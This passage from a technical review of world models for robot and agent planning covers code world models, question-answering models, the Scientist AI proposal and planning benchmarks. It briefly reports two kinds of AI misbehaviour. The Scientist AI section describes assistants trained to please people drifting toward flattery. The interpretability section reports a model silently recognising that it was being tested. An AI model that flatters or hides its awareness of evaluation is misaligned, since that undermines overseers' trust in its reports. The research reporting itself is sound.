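The names with question marks are slots, so the rule covers every key and every door. Terms such as *holding* and *locked* are *predicates*, which are true or false of particular objects. A planner can use the rules, the starting facts and a goal to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The rule doesn't specify how to turn a key, so another component has to translate the action into movements.

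*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents TheoryCoder, a system that plans with two world models. People write the first as PDDL rules, and GPT-4o writes the second as a Python program that predicts the effect of each small movement. The planner uses the rules to find a sequence of large steps. TheoryCoder then uses the Python program to search for movements that achieve each step's effects. If the plan fails in the real game, TheoryCoder sends GPT-4o the differences between the predicted and actual states, labeled with the step in which they occurred.

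One such repair came from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which players change the rules by pushing words together. Forming the sentence "rock is flag" turns rocks into flags, but TheoryCoder's program predicted that the rock would stay a rock. The error report showed that the rock was missing and a flag had the same coordinates. GPT-4o added code that replaces rocks with flags when that sentence is present. The printed repair covers only rocks and flags, so a sentence that turned walls into keys would presumably require another repair.

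TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels of four grid games with 11 calls to GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, asked to plan directly, solved 22 with 132 calls. In Baba Is You, o1 failed four of 13 levels even with the correct transition program and a winning high-level plan, so its main problem was working out the movements. The PDDL rules made the search much faster. One Sokoban level took 0.4 seconds with them and 150 seconds without them.

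Some of these rules contain advice as well as facts. TheoryCoder's rule for dropping an object lists "not near a door" among its effects. Dropping a key doesn't move it away from a door, but listing this effect makes the system look for a spot where the key won't block the way. In Sokoban, the rule for storing a box requires that no other box gets stuck. These handwritten rules therefore give the system part of the solution.

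In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed most of this help. In TheoryCoder-2, GPT-4o sees a few unrelated examples, then writes the PDDL rules itself, along with small programs that check whether each predicate is true. TheoryCoder-2 used about 33,000 tokens on a level that required unlocking a door. It then used 2,000 to 2,500 on each of three harder levels that combined unlocking doors with picking things up, compared with about 120,000 for WorldCoder. It solved two of the three, and no other agent solved both. On easy levels, asking a language model directly for a plan used fewer tokens.

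For real objects, the system also has to decide from sensor data whether each predicate is true. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write both the rules and the starting facts for robot manipulation tasks. The model receives one expert demonstration, a description of the task, and the names of the robot's available actions. An image may not show whether a mug is inside a cupboard or in front of it, so the model can use tools for reasoning about geometry and the order of events. The system corrects the rules when they contain syntax errors, don't match the demonstrated task, or fail during execution. It succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a planner that relied on a vision-language model directly. It learns when to use actions such as grasping, but the robot must already be able to perform them.

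### Passing every test and still losing

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong in a situation they don't cover. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this in a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule could predict every move in the random test games correctly, and it was right at least 98% of the time in the states that the planner visited. An agent that planned without the rule won 40.4% of its games against one that planned with it, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% for an evenly matched pair.

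The expected harm from missing a rule in this way is

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1 - r)^N$$

where c is the cost of playing without the rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of test games. Here c is 0.091 and r is 0.025. With five test games, there is an 88% chance that none of them reveals the rule, so the expected loss is about 0.08. With 100 test games, it is below 0.01. But a rule that comes up in only one random game in 10,000 would probably escape 100 tests too.

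The same problem affects hidden information. Aguilar Martín wrote a game, Beacon, and a faulty inference function that made no errors in 8,156 checks on random play but lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed four errors, which is a good argument for testing programs where planners will use them. Lehrach and colleagues included games by a competent planner when they measured accuracy, but not in the tests that decided which programs to repair. However, the competent planner in Aguilar Martín's test used the correct rules, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have. Like TheoryCoder, the robot can carry out its plans and learn from the failures, but some of those failures will break things.

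A program that models physics can also contain the wrong kind of equation. Recordings of soft shoves to empty mugs (m = 1) and full ones (m = 2) fit the rules 20/m² and 35 − 15m equally well. For a half-full mug (m = 1.5), the rules predict slides of 8.9 cm and 12.5 cm. For a mug with m = 3, the second rule predicts a slide of 10 cm backward. The system in *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) first chooses the form of the equations by running experiments, such as shoving a half-full mug, and then fits the numbers using predictions over several steps. It still needs a small set of candidate forms for each environment.

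### From images to symbols

Most of these systems start with a list of objects and their properties. PoE-World gets its list from an object detector. Its designers had to modify the detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. TheoryCoder-2 needs a text description of the scene and is sensitive to its wording. When the description listed *open_door* and *closed_door* as separate objects, GPT-4o wrote programs that assumed open doors had vanished. It wrote working programs when the description instead listed a door with the properties *closed* and *locked*.

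World models are easier to write as programs for software agents, because computers already store much of the agents' environment as symbols. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents web environments as a finite set of states with fixed transitions that another program can check.

In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model that writes code keeps track of the state of a virtual world, and a video model draws it. This could make up for a short memory like Dreamer 4's, because a wall recorded in code stays there until something changes the code. But robots need to turn images into symbols, which this system doesn't do.

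### Who can check the program

WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge has fewer than 100 lines of code and is easy to read, but it is badly wrong. PoE-World's model has more than 4,000 lines, divided into small programs, each of which an engineer can understand in a few seconds. Its predictions depend on every program that applies and on the programs' weights, so correcting one program may not change a prediction if others outweigh it. The engineer can still list the programs that affected a bad prediction, which is much easier than finding the source of an error in a neural network.

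The language model that writes the program is a black box, but people can test the program without knowing why the model wrote each line. The tests in the DeepMind experiments came from recordings of the real games, so Gemini couldn't pass them just by writing plausible code. Predicates are harder to check, because if GPT-4o misunderstands what *open* means, the same mistake can affect both the planning rule and the program that checks whether the rule worked.

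It is also unclear how much these language models learn from the recordings. Baba Is You and Montezuma's Revenge are well-known games, so the models may have already read about their rules, and the DeepMind team supplied its new games' rules in words. When Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak rule out of the instructions, two sizes of GPT-5.4 failed to recover it from examples, even ones chosen to show it. He concludes that they translate rules into code rather than infer them. His evidence covers one missing rule in one game, and GPT-4o did correct TheoryCoder's mistakes about rocks, though what it had read may have helped. A robot's language model will know that keys open doors, but if a particular cupboard opens only when someone lifts the door while turning the key, the robot will have to learn that from its own recordings.

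## Asking a world model questions

A person can use a code world model to answer "Will the cupboard open?" by turning the question into a call to the program. Other systems accept questions in ordinary language, which is easier for the person asking but can make it harder to tell where an answer comes from and whether the robot will act on it.

### Searching a stored map

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot for "something to drink tea from". The robot can search an *open-vocabulary scene graph*, a map of the objects the robot has seen, their positions, and relations such as "on" and "inside". "Open-vocabulary" means people can search with words that nobody chose as labels in advance.

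To build the map, the robot picks out each object in its camera images and merges different views of the same object. An encoder such as CLIP then turns each object's picture into a list of numbers, v. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar lists. The robot encodes the request as another list, q, and chooses the object i with the highest similarity:

$$\text{similarity}_i = \frac{q \cdot v_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

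For a request such as "the mug behind the glass", the robot can also pass its list of objects and relations to a language model and ask which object fits.

This kind of search always returns a best match, even in a kitchen with no mugs, so engineers have to set a minimum similarity. The map goes out of date when someone moves the mug. It also has no transition function, so a robot can't use it to predict what a shove would do.

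*VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a planner for manufacturing that keeps the state of the world in a database. A vision-language model proposes each step and writes out its reasoning, and a checker compares the reasoning with the database before the robot moves. For example, the checker can reject a step if the reasoning assumes the gripper is empty but the database shows it holding a mug. The checker may still approve a faulty step when the reasoning relies on an error that is also in the database.

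### Yes-or-no questions about the future

*Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu et al., 2025) trains a network to answer questions about what will be true after a sequence of actions, without generating an image of the future. The Semantic World Model (SWM) takes in actions and outputs words, the reverse of a VLA.

The model builds on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds a matrix that turns each action into a vector the same size as the word vectors. It takes in a camera image, the proposed actions and a question. Its training data came from simulators. For each recorded moment, a program looked up where the objects were some steps later and generated questions with correct answers, such as whether two blocks were touching.

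To plan, someone writes a set of questions Q for the task, with a desired answer A* and a weight W for each. The value of an action sequence a in state S is

$$V(S,a) = \sum_i W_i \, p(A_i^* \mid S, a, Q_i)$$

For the mug, the questions could be "Is the mug on the spot?" with weight 1 and "Is the glass upright?" with weight 2. Suppose the network gives "yes" probabilities of 90% and 60% after a hard shove, and 70% and 95% after a soft one. The hard shove scores 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 and the soft one 0.7 + 1.9 = 2.6, so the robot shoves softly. For harder tasks, a policy that copies demonstrations proposes the first plan, and gradient ascent adjusts the actions to raise the score.

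Using SWM raised average success from 14.4% for the copying policies to 81.6% on simulated block-moving tasks, and from 45.3% to 76.0% in a second simulator. On four two-stage tasks, SWM averaged 56%, compared with 4% for both the copying policy and a video model. The video model generated future frames, and a separate step answered questions about them. The video model's search used sampling, while SWM's used gradients, so some of SWM's advantage may come from the search method.

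SWM correctly answered 93% of questions about the future in one simulator and 97% in the other. Its accuracy was about 88% in scenes with unfamiliar colors. All the planning took place in simulation. For real robots, other vision-language models might supply the training answers. Berg and colleagues found that such models agreed with the true answers 87–92% of the time on data that included recordings of real robots.

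Yes-or-no answers also leave out detail. The answer to "Will the mug touch the glass?" doesn't show whether the gap will be 2 mm or 2 cm, and Zidan and colleagues call it an open question whether this approach works for precise manipulation. Adding up separate answers can also hide how they are related. Suppose the goals are to put the mug on the spot and keep the glass upright. One plan has an even chance of achieving both or neither, and another always achieves exactly one, chosen at random. Each goal has a 50% chance under either plan, so the plans get equal scores. The question "Is the mug on the spot and the glass upright?" would distinguish them, but only if someone thinks to ask it.

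### Predictions in sentences

Longer tasks need predictions about steps such as heating a pan, which a model can write as text. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta to do this. Given a video and a goal such as "cook tomato and eggs", the Vision Language World Model (VLWM) writes a list of actions, each followed by the change it should cause. After "Preheat the skillet on the stove", for example, it writes that the skillet goes from cold to hot. The training text came from 180,000 videos. One model captioned them, and another turned the captions into goals, actions and changes.

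VLWM can write a single plan from start to finish, or write 20 and use a *critic*, a smaller language model, to choose among them. The critic is trained to give a plan a lower score, which is better, when a sensible next step is added, and a higher score when the added step comes from an unrelated task or the steps are out of order.

On tests that ask for the next three or four steps of an activity, VLWM got the whole sequence right 3.2 percentage points more often, on average, than the best earlier system. Five people also compared pairs of plans from different systems. Their choices gave VLWM with the critic an Elo score of 1261, compared with 1099 for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger language model. That gap means people would prefer VLWM's plan about 72% of the time.

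The paper's headline claim, that searching with the critic improves the Elo score by 27%, is less convincing. The results table lists the comparison score, 992, as VLWM without search, but the text describes it as the score for plans the critic rated *worst*. If the text is right, the 27% overstates the gain over an ordinary single plan. A percentage change in Elo score also means little, because the predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores.

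There is better evidence that the written predictions are useful. When the researchers removed the descriptions of changes and left only the actions, the critic's accuracy at recognizing when a plan had reached its goal fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. On first-person kitchen videos, it fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. But this experiment used descriptions that another model extracted from complete videos, so it doesn't show that VLWM's own predictions come true.

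A software agent can get text predictions from an ordinary language model by listing the possible clicks, asking the model what each would do, and then asking which result would best serve the user's goal. WebDreamer works roughly this way. *MobileWorldBench* (2025) argues that text suits phone screens better than images do, because an image generator has to invent an app's content and draw it legibly, while a text prediction only has to describe what changes. In its example, GPT-Image struggled to draw the next screen, but GPT-4o described the change accurately.

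Chen and colleagues consider prompting a language model inadequate for planning because the model isn't directly grounded in sensory experience. That objection is weaker for websites, which consist largely of text. But a language model may have learned that "Place order" usually opens a confirmation page, but not whether a particular shop charges the card immediately.

### Averaging over theories

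A single confident prediction is dangerous if another explanation fits the evidence almost as well. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would weigh many theories by how well they explain the data D, and answer a question x by averaging over them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here y is a possible answer and θ is a theory. Suppose the mug has stopped after 5 cm, and someone asks whether a hard shove would now send it off the counter. One theory, with a probability of 98%, is that the mug is full, and then the chance of it going off is 1%. The other, with a probability of 2%, is that the mug is empty and was on a sticky patch, and then the chance is 95%. The weighted average is about 2.9%, nearly three times the answer from the likelier theory alone. Real questions involve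 far too many theories to list, so a network has to learn to approximate the average.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, calls this network the Predictor. It would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people makes them choose answers based on the answers' effects, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

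Human text is full of goals and false claims, so the Predictor's training data would separate what someone said from what is true. For example, "this mug is unbreakable" on a shop's website would become evidence that the shop said so. An engineer could then ask for the probability that the mug is unbreakable, rather than the probability that a shop would call it unbreakable. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, and accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a network to report everything it has encoded.

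The Predictor could also check another agent's plans. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate rule could block the patch if the risk of harm was too high.

This check fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such coordinated errors are rare before training and that training doesn't directly reward them. The proof depends on that rarity, which is hard to confirm for a real network. A gap in the training data, such as a lack of examples of sticky counters, could also cause related errors across many questions,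 even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

The guarantee doesn't prevent people from building the Predictor into an agent. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, Bengio has since extended the design to do this and believes the extended design keeps its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and they expect it to arrive too late to matter. The case for Scientist AI is so far mainly theoretical, with no success rate to compare with those of SWM and VLWM.

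### Exploring first, answering later

SWM's training data already contained the kinds of question it was later tested on. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a method for testing what agents learn when they explore without a reward. An agent first explores an environment with no time limit and can reset it at any time. It then gets a goal in a changed version of the environment. The agent knows the type of test in advance, but not the details. Its score depends only on what it does, so the method works for people and for any kind of model.

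AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve randomness. They include simulations of plant growth and strategy games such as Nim. Each has three tests, for a total of 129:

- **Prediction:** The agent watches a sequence in which part of the grid is eventually hidden, then picks the correct contents of the hidden part from six options.
- **Planning:** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.
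- **Change detection:** One rule changes during play, and the agent has to identify the first moment when this happened. Late answers earn partial credit.

The researchers recruited 517 people and tested five language models, then added the newer Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2% overall. The models did much worse:

| Model | Overall | Prediction | Planning | Change detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
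| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |

(Two of the overall figures differ slightly from the averages of their rows.)

The comparison favors humans. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score because many online participants make little effort. A pass-or-fail problem therefore counts as fully solved if just five of the 20 people solved it, while each model had only one attempt.

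Even so, the original five models did badly. Guessing scores 16.7% on the prediction tests. An agent acting at random reached 39.9% of the planning goals within 1,000 moves, more than any of the five models. This comparison is rough because the models may have stopped before 1,000 moves.

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the models explored. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but for every model the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which lets a person change one thing and compare the results.

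Waiting can reveal whether an object moves on its own. In one attempt, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and concluded that the left key moved it right and the other three moved it left. It didn't mention waiting in its notes. In the test phase, the cell moved even when nobody pressed anything.

The models also tended to keep relying on their original rules after seeing evidence against them. This may matter more than exploration, because the five models saw most of the environments' rules in operation while exploring. They triggered between 69% and 83% of the rules, compared with 92.5% for people. The researchers caution that their evidence about resets is only a correlation. Scores also varied with the wording of the instructions. Across four versions, Claude 4 Sonnet's average score in eight of the environments ranged from 6% to 26%.

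AutumnBench measures how well an agent uses its world model as well as how accurate the model is, so an agent with a good model can still score low. One agent in the tests could run each environment's actual code, yet it did worse than people on all three types of test. One limitation was its planner, which searched only ten moves ahead.

Opus 4.6 is the newest model in these results. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests some stronger models released since then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting how a grid will change over up to 64 steps. But it gives the models the rules, so it doesn't test whether they can discover them.

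### Whether an answer reflects what the agent will do

AutumnBench scores only actions, so it doesn't test whether an agent's stated predictions match its behavior. People who query a robot before it moves need to know whether its answers match what it will do.

Users can first check whether a world model's answers agree with each other. The probabilities for "Will the mug stay on the counter?" and "Will the mug fall off?" should add up to 100%. SWM answers each question separately, so nothing guarantees this, though its training includes several wordings of each type of question. Answers based on one predicted image are less likely to conflict, but an error in that image can make them all wrong.

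The probabilities should also be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Good calibration on average isn't enough for planning. Suppose a robot considers 100 shoves, each with a 10% chance of success, and its model estimates 99 of them correctly but gives the last one 95%. The average error is less than one percentage point, yet the planner will choose the overestimated shove. Engineers therefore need to check calibration on the plans the robot selects.

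How much a world model's answers affect actions depends on the design. SWM uses its answers to score plans, so changing them can change what the robot does. Changing VLWM's written predictions can also change the plan when the critic uses them to choose one. When VLWM writes a single plan, each prediction may influence the next action, but the model might have written the same action without that prediction. An engineer could test this by changing "the skillet is hot" to "the skillet is still cold" and checking whether the next step changes.

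For language models, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal information that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

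Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

The researchers found that these reportable representations make up a small part of what the model computes. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the model uses some of the same information to reason and to answer questions about its reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

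So a language model's answers can draw on the information that guides its behavior, but they may leave some of it out. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" when the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. But the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to robots. A VLA's estimate of how slippery the counter is might affect its movements without the VLA being able to report it. The VLA could then output "I don't know" when asked how slippery the counter is and still push the mug the right distance.

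## Effects on planning and task performance

A robot can push a mug the right distance without being able to report how slippery the counter is. But a task with many steps usually requires searching for a plan, and the form of the world model determines which search methods work.

### Sampling and gradients

Any world model that accepts actions lets a planner sample candidate action sequences and compare their rollouts. This works for opaque latent models and video generators, as long as something can score the final state. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) improves on purely random sampling by scoring a batch of random sequences, keeping the best few, sampling the next batch from sequences similar to those, and repeating.

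If the model is *differentiable*, the planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would change the score. Suppose a shove of strength u sends a full mug 5u² cm, and the mug should stop at 20 cm. The planner minimizes the squared error, whose gradient is

$$\frac{d}{du}(5u^2 - 20)^2 = 20u\,(5u^2 - 20)$$

At u = 1, the mug moves 5 cm and the gradient is −300. Subtracting 0.002 times the gradient raises u to 1.6, which moves the mug 12.8 cm. Two more corrections bring u to 1.96 and the distance to 19.2 cm. If a plan contains hundreds of adjustable numbers, one gradient calculation shows how to change all of them.

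Gradients only describe the effects of small changes. If a robot's gripper would miss a mug completely, a slightly harder shove would miss it too, so the gradient is zero. Actions like taking a key and opening a door have nothing in between, so a planner that uses gradients has to invent intermediate values to choose between them.

### A billion sequences

Suppose the mug is in a locked cupboard, and the robot has to end up holding it, full of water, with the cupboard locked again. The robot has one hand and eight actions: take the key, put down the key, open the door, lock the door, take the mug, put the mug on the counter, put the mug in the cupboard, and fill the mug. The shortest plan has ten steps:

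1. Take the key, open the door, put down the key.
2. Take the mug, fill it, put it on the counter.
3. Take the key, lock the door, put down the key, take the mug.

The only other ten-step plan that works fills the mug last. With eight choices at each of ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 sequences, so a thousand random samples have about a 1 in 537,000 chance of including either one. CEM does better only if the score rewards partial progress, such as an open door.

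Explicit rules eliminate most of these sequences in advance. The robot can take something only with an empty hand, and can reach into the cupboard only when the door is open. It needs the key in its hand to open or lock the door, and the mug in its hand to fill it or put it down. It can't open an open door, lock a locked one or fill a full mug. Only 363 of the sequences satisfy these preconditions at every step.

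Subgoals also shrink the search. Suppose the robot has to be holding the mug after four steps and have a full mug on the counter after six. Even without preconditions, the planner then has to try only 8⁴ + 8² + 8⁴ = 8,256 short sequences. Subgoals can also help an opaque model, as they did when people gave V-JEPA 2-AC photographs of intermediate stages, but somebody still has to choose good ones.

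Recognizing when two action sequences lead to the same state reduces the search the most. For example, taking the key and putting it down again changes nothing. The rules allow only 20 combinations of what the robot is holding, whether the door is open, where the mug is, and whether it is full. A planner that explores each state once has at most 38 moves to consider. With a latent model, two routes to the same situation will rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the planner needs a rule for how similar two states must be to count as one.

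| Search method | What the planner has to try |
| --- | --- |
| Every sequence | 1,073,741,824 sequences |
| Two subgoals | 8,256 short sequences |
| Preconditions | 363 sequences |
| Preconditions, exploring each state once | At most 38 moves |

Rules that list the effects of actions also let the planner search backward from the goal. If the robot must end up holding the mug, the last action can only be taking the mug or filling it, because every other action leaves the robot without the mug in its hand. The planner works out what must have been true before each of these actions and repeats this until it reaches the current state. A network that computes the next state from the current one usually can't run in reverse.

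The planner can also derive a *heuristic*, an estimate of how many steps remain, from the rules. One method is to ignore everything that actions undo. In this simplified kitchen, the hand still counts as empty after the robot takes the key, and the cupboard still counts as locked after the door opens, so four steps are enough: take the key, open the door, take the mug, fill it. The real plan can't be shorter than that. If the planner already has a ten-step plan, it can abandon any partial plan whose length plus the estimate is ten or more.

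These rules do not determine how hard to push a mug, so systems such as TheoryCoder search over them to find the steps of a plan and use a more detailed model to find the movements.

### Changing the task without retraining

Suppose the owner doesn't want the robot to handle a full mug while the cupboard is open, in case water splashes onto the shelves. With explicit rules, the planner can discard every state in which the mug is full and the door is open. This eliminates the plan that fills the mug early and leaves the one that fills it last. If the owner replaces the lock with a latch that the robot can operate with an empty hand, an engineer can edit two preconditions, and the planner will find a plan with only six steps.

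An opaque world model allows some of these changes. V-JEPA 2-AC accepts a new goal as a photograph, and SWM accepts new questions. A planner can enforce a constraint on any model, given a reliable readout that detects violations. A changed rule is harder, because the network has to learn about the latch from new recordings. This difficulty accounted for part of CGWM's advantage over LeWM when the door in Two Rooms changed.

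### Plans that work only inside the model

A planner *exploits* its model when it finds actions that work in the model only because the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did this when it made fireballs vanish. More search can make the problem worse. Suppose all the shoves are equally good, and the errors in their predicted scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The best-looking of 10 shoves is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by 2.5, and the best of 1,000 by 3.2.

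Readable models can have the same problem. The formula 35 − 15m fits the recordings of full and empty mugs but predicts that a heavy enough mug will slide backward. A planner using this formula to bring such a mug closer to the robot would push it away. With a readable model, however, an engineer could find the error by reading the formula.

In *EV-WM*, Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026) add a readable check to an opaque model. The planner uses CEM to propose actions, and a network predicts the resulting image features. A second network translates those features into named events, such as "the drawer is open" or "the object is on the target". The system then scores the events:

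$$S = S_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{semantic}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{physical}} - 0.1\,U$$

The first term measures progress on the task, the second whether the events fit the task's rules, and the third whether they are physically plausible. U penalizes uncertainty. The planner combines this score with a measure of how closely the predicted features match the goal.

The improvements were small. In a maze with random targets, success rose from 90% to 94% with the best balance between the two measures, but fell to 84% with another balance. In a task with a wall to get around, success rose from 88% to 92%.

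The robot manipulation results show that a high score doesn't guarantee success. On 1,600 test examples, the check scored a successful example above an unsuccessful one 99.4% of the time. In 200 offline tests, the planner's actions scored higher than a recorded demonstration 89.5% of the time. But when the researchers ran actions in the simulator, the demonstrations succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and the planner's actions in only 75. CEM had found actions that the model and its check scored too highly. This fits the description of model exploitation, though Wang and colleagues don't use the term.

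The remedy was to use the planner's actions only when they scored clearly better than the demonstration. This raised success to 88 of 100, but the increase could easily be due to chance. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also has no demonstration to fall back on. The check depends on an accurate rollout as well. If the first network wrongly predicts that the mug will reach the target, the second will probably output the event "mug on target".

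*World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) works with networks that generate future video and actions together. After the robot acts, the system compares the future it predicted with what the camera recorded. It uses the mismatch to train a small predictor that helps choose among later candidates, while the main network stays unchanged. This can catch recurring errors, but the robot has to make a mistake before the system can learn from it.

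### One program proposes and another checks

A language model can often suggest a sensible plan without searching, but some of its plans won't work. For the locked cupboard, it might suggest taking the key, opening the door and taking the mug. A program that checks the plan by applying the rules one step at a time would reject it, because the robot's hand still holds the key at the third step. The program can send that error back to the language model, which tries again. Such a checker is *sound* if every plan it approves works under the rules.

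Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable proposer into a reliable planner if a checker can pick out the good plans. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance of being good, ten proposals have an 89% chance of including at least one good plan. The checker's errors matter more when good plans are rare. If it approves every good plan but also 5% of bad ones, about 17% of approved plans are bad when 20% of proposals are good, and 83% are bad when only 1% of proposals are good.

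*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) places this scheme among systems such as AlphaGeometry, in which a model generates candidates and a separate program tests them. The LLM+P system uses a language model only to translate a request into a formal planning problem, which an ordinary planner then solves using rules that people supplied.

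Both approaches need correct rules. Rodionov notes that when a robot has to discover the rules, a complete checker usually isn't available. The robot can replay recorded actions through its model and look for mismatches, but this can miss errors, as can the tests for code world models. It can also check its plan as it goes by predicting the result of each action before performing it, comparing the prediction with what happens, and abandoning the rest of the plan if the prediction was wrong.

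### The argument that readability costs performance

Most new robots don't use explicit rules, even though such rules can make search much easier. The usual explanation is that named variables discard information, that hand-made structure performs worse than larger networks with more data, and that the best general-purpose robots are opaque. Together, these claims suggest that insisting on readable models leads to worse robots.

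A world model built from named variables can leave out information that a robot needs. A model with variables only for a mug's position, velocity and mass can't represent which way the handle points, so a robot can't use it to hang the mug on a hook. Designers can add unlabeled variables to capture some of what the named ones miss. Opaque models also discard information. TD-MPC2's training, for example, does little to preserve information that doesn't affect reward. Lost information matters only when it affects the task, and with a readable model, people can at least see which variables are missing.

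There is good evidence that hand-designed structure can hurt performance. In June 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI competitions, gave awards to the best open-source programs for playing unfamiliar games. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that its hand-designed tools made its language model play worse. It credited its progress to better models and the use of images. The third-place team got its best score with all of its added components turned off.

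However, Tufa Labs's program also plays by writing and running Python code. The team removed human-designed structure and let the model write its own. Language models that get better at writing programs should also get better at writing readable world models, so scale doesn't necessarily favor opaque world models.

The claim about robots is the strongest of the three. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on November 10, 2026. The humanoid robot Apollo 2 used it to sort metal brackets into trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, and succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). In the laboratory, DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions, depending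 on the task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster.

These are the company's own figures. As 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials the factory test included or how long it lasted. A 96% success rate may be too low for a production line, where one misplaced bracket in 25 would cause a lot of extra work.

The company Physical Intelligence tested an opaque model, π0.6, on difficult household tasks in late 2025. After further training on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data, its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A vision-language model that received the extra training but had never trained on a large collection of robot data completed none of the tasks.

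Both models in that comparison are opaque, so it shows the value of robot data but not the effect of readability. To show that readability lowers performance, researchers would have to train a readable system and an opaque one on the same data with similar computing power. The success of vision-language-action models (VLAs) isn't enough to show this, because companies have invested far more in them than in readable alternatives.

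Readable models also have some performance advantages. In Pong, a standard reinforcement learning method needed more than a million steps to match what PoE-World learned from a few thousand frames. Editing a rule let CGWM handle a changed door. These results come from games with clearly defined objects, which suit readable models best, so they don't show that such a model could learn a physical task such as tying a bow.

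Many robots may be able to combine an explicit plan with an opaque policy. A language model can write a robot program, or a *task graph*, which lists the steps of a job and which ones must come first, and an opaque policy can carry out each step. In the graph for the cupboard, an arrow would run from "open door" to "take mug", and the VLA would handle the grasping. PDDL-ART divides the work in a similar way and did better than a planner that relied on a vision-language model directly. According to 凤凰网, the Mercedes-Benz system also uses one model to track the overall workflow and another to control the arms and hands. Both are neural networks, but engineers could replace or supplement the workflow model with an explicit list of steps without having to write rules for contact forces.

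### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, tests whether an AI system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Each turn-based game has several levels and no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes, compared with people new to the game. People can solve all the games.

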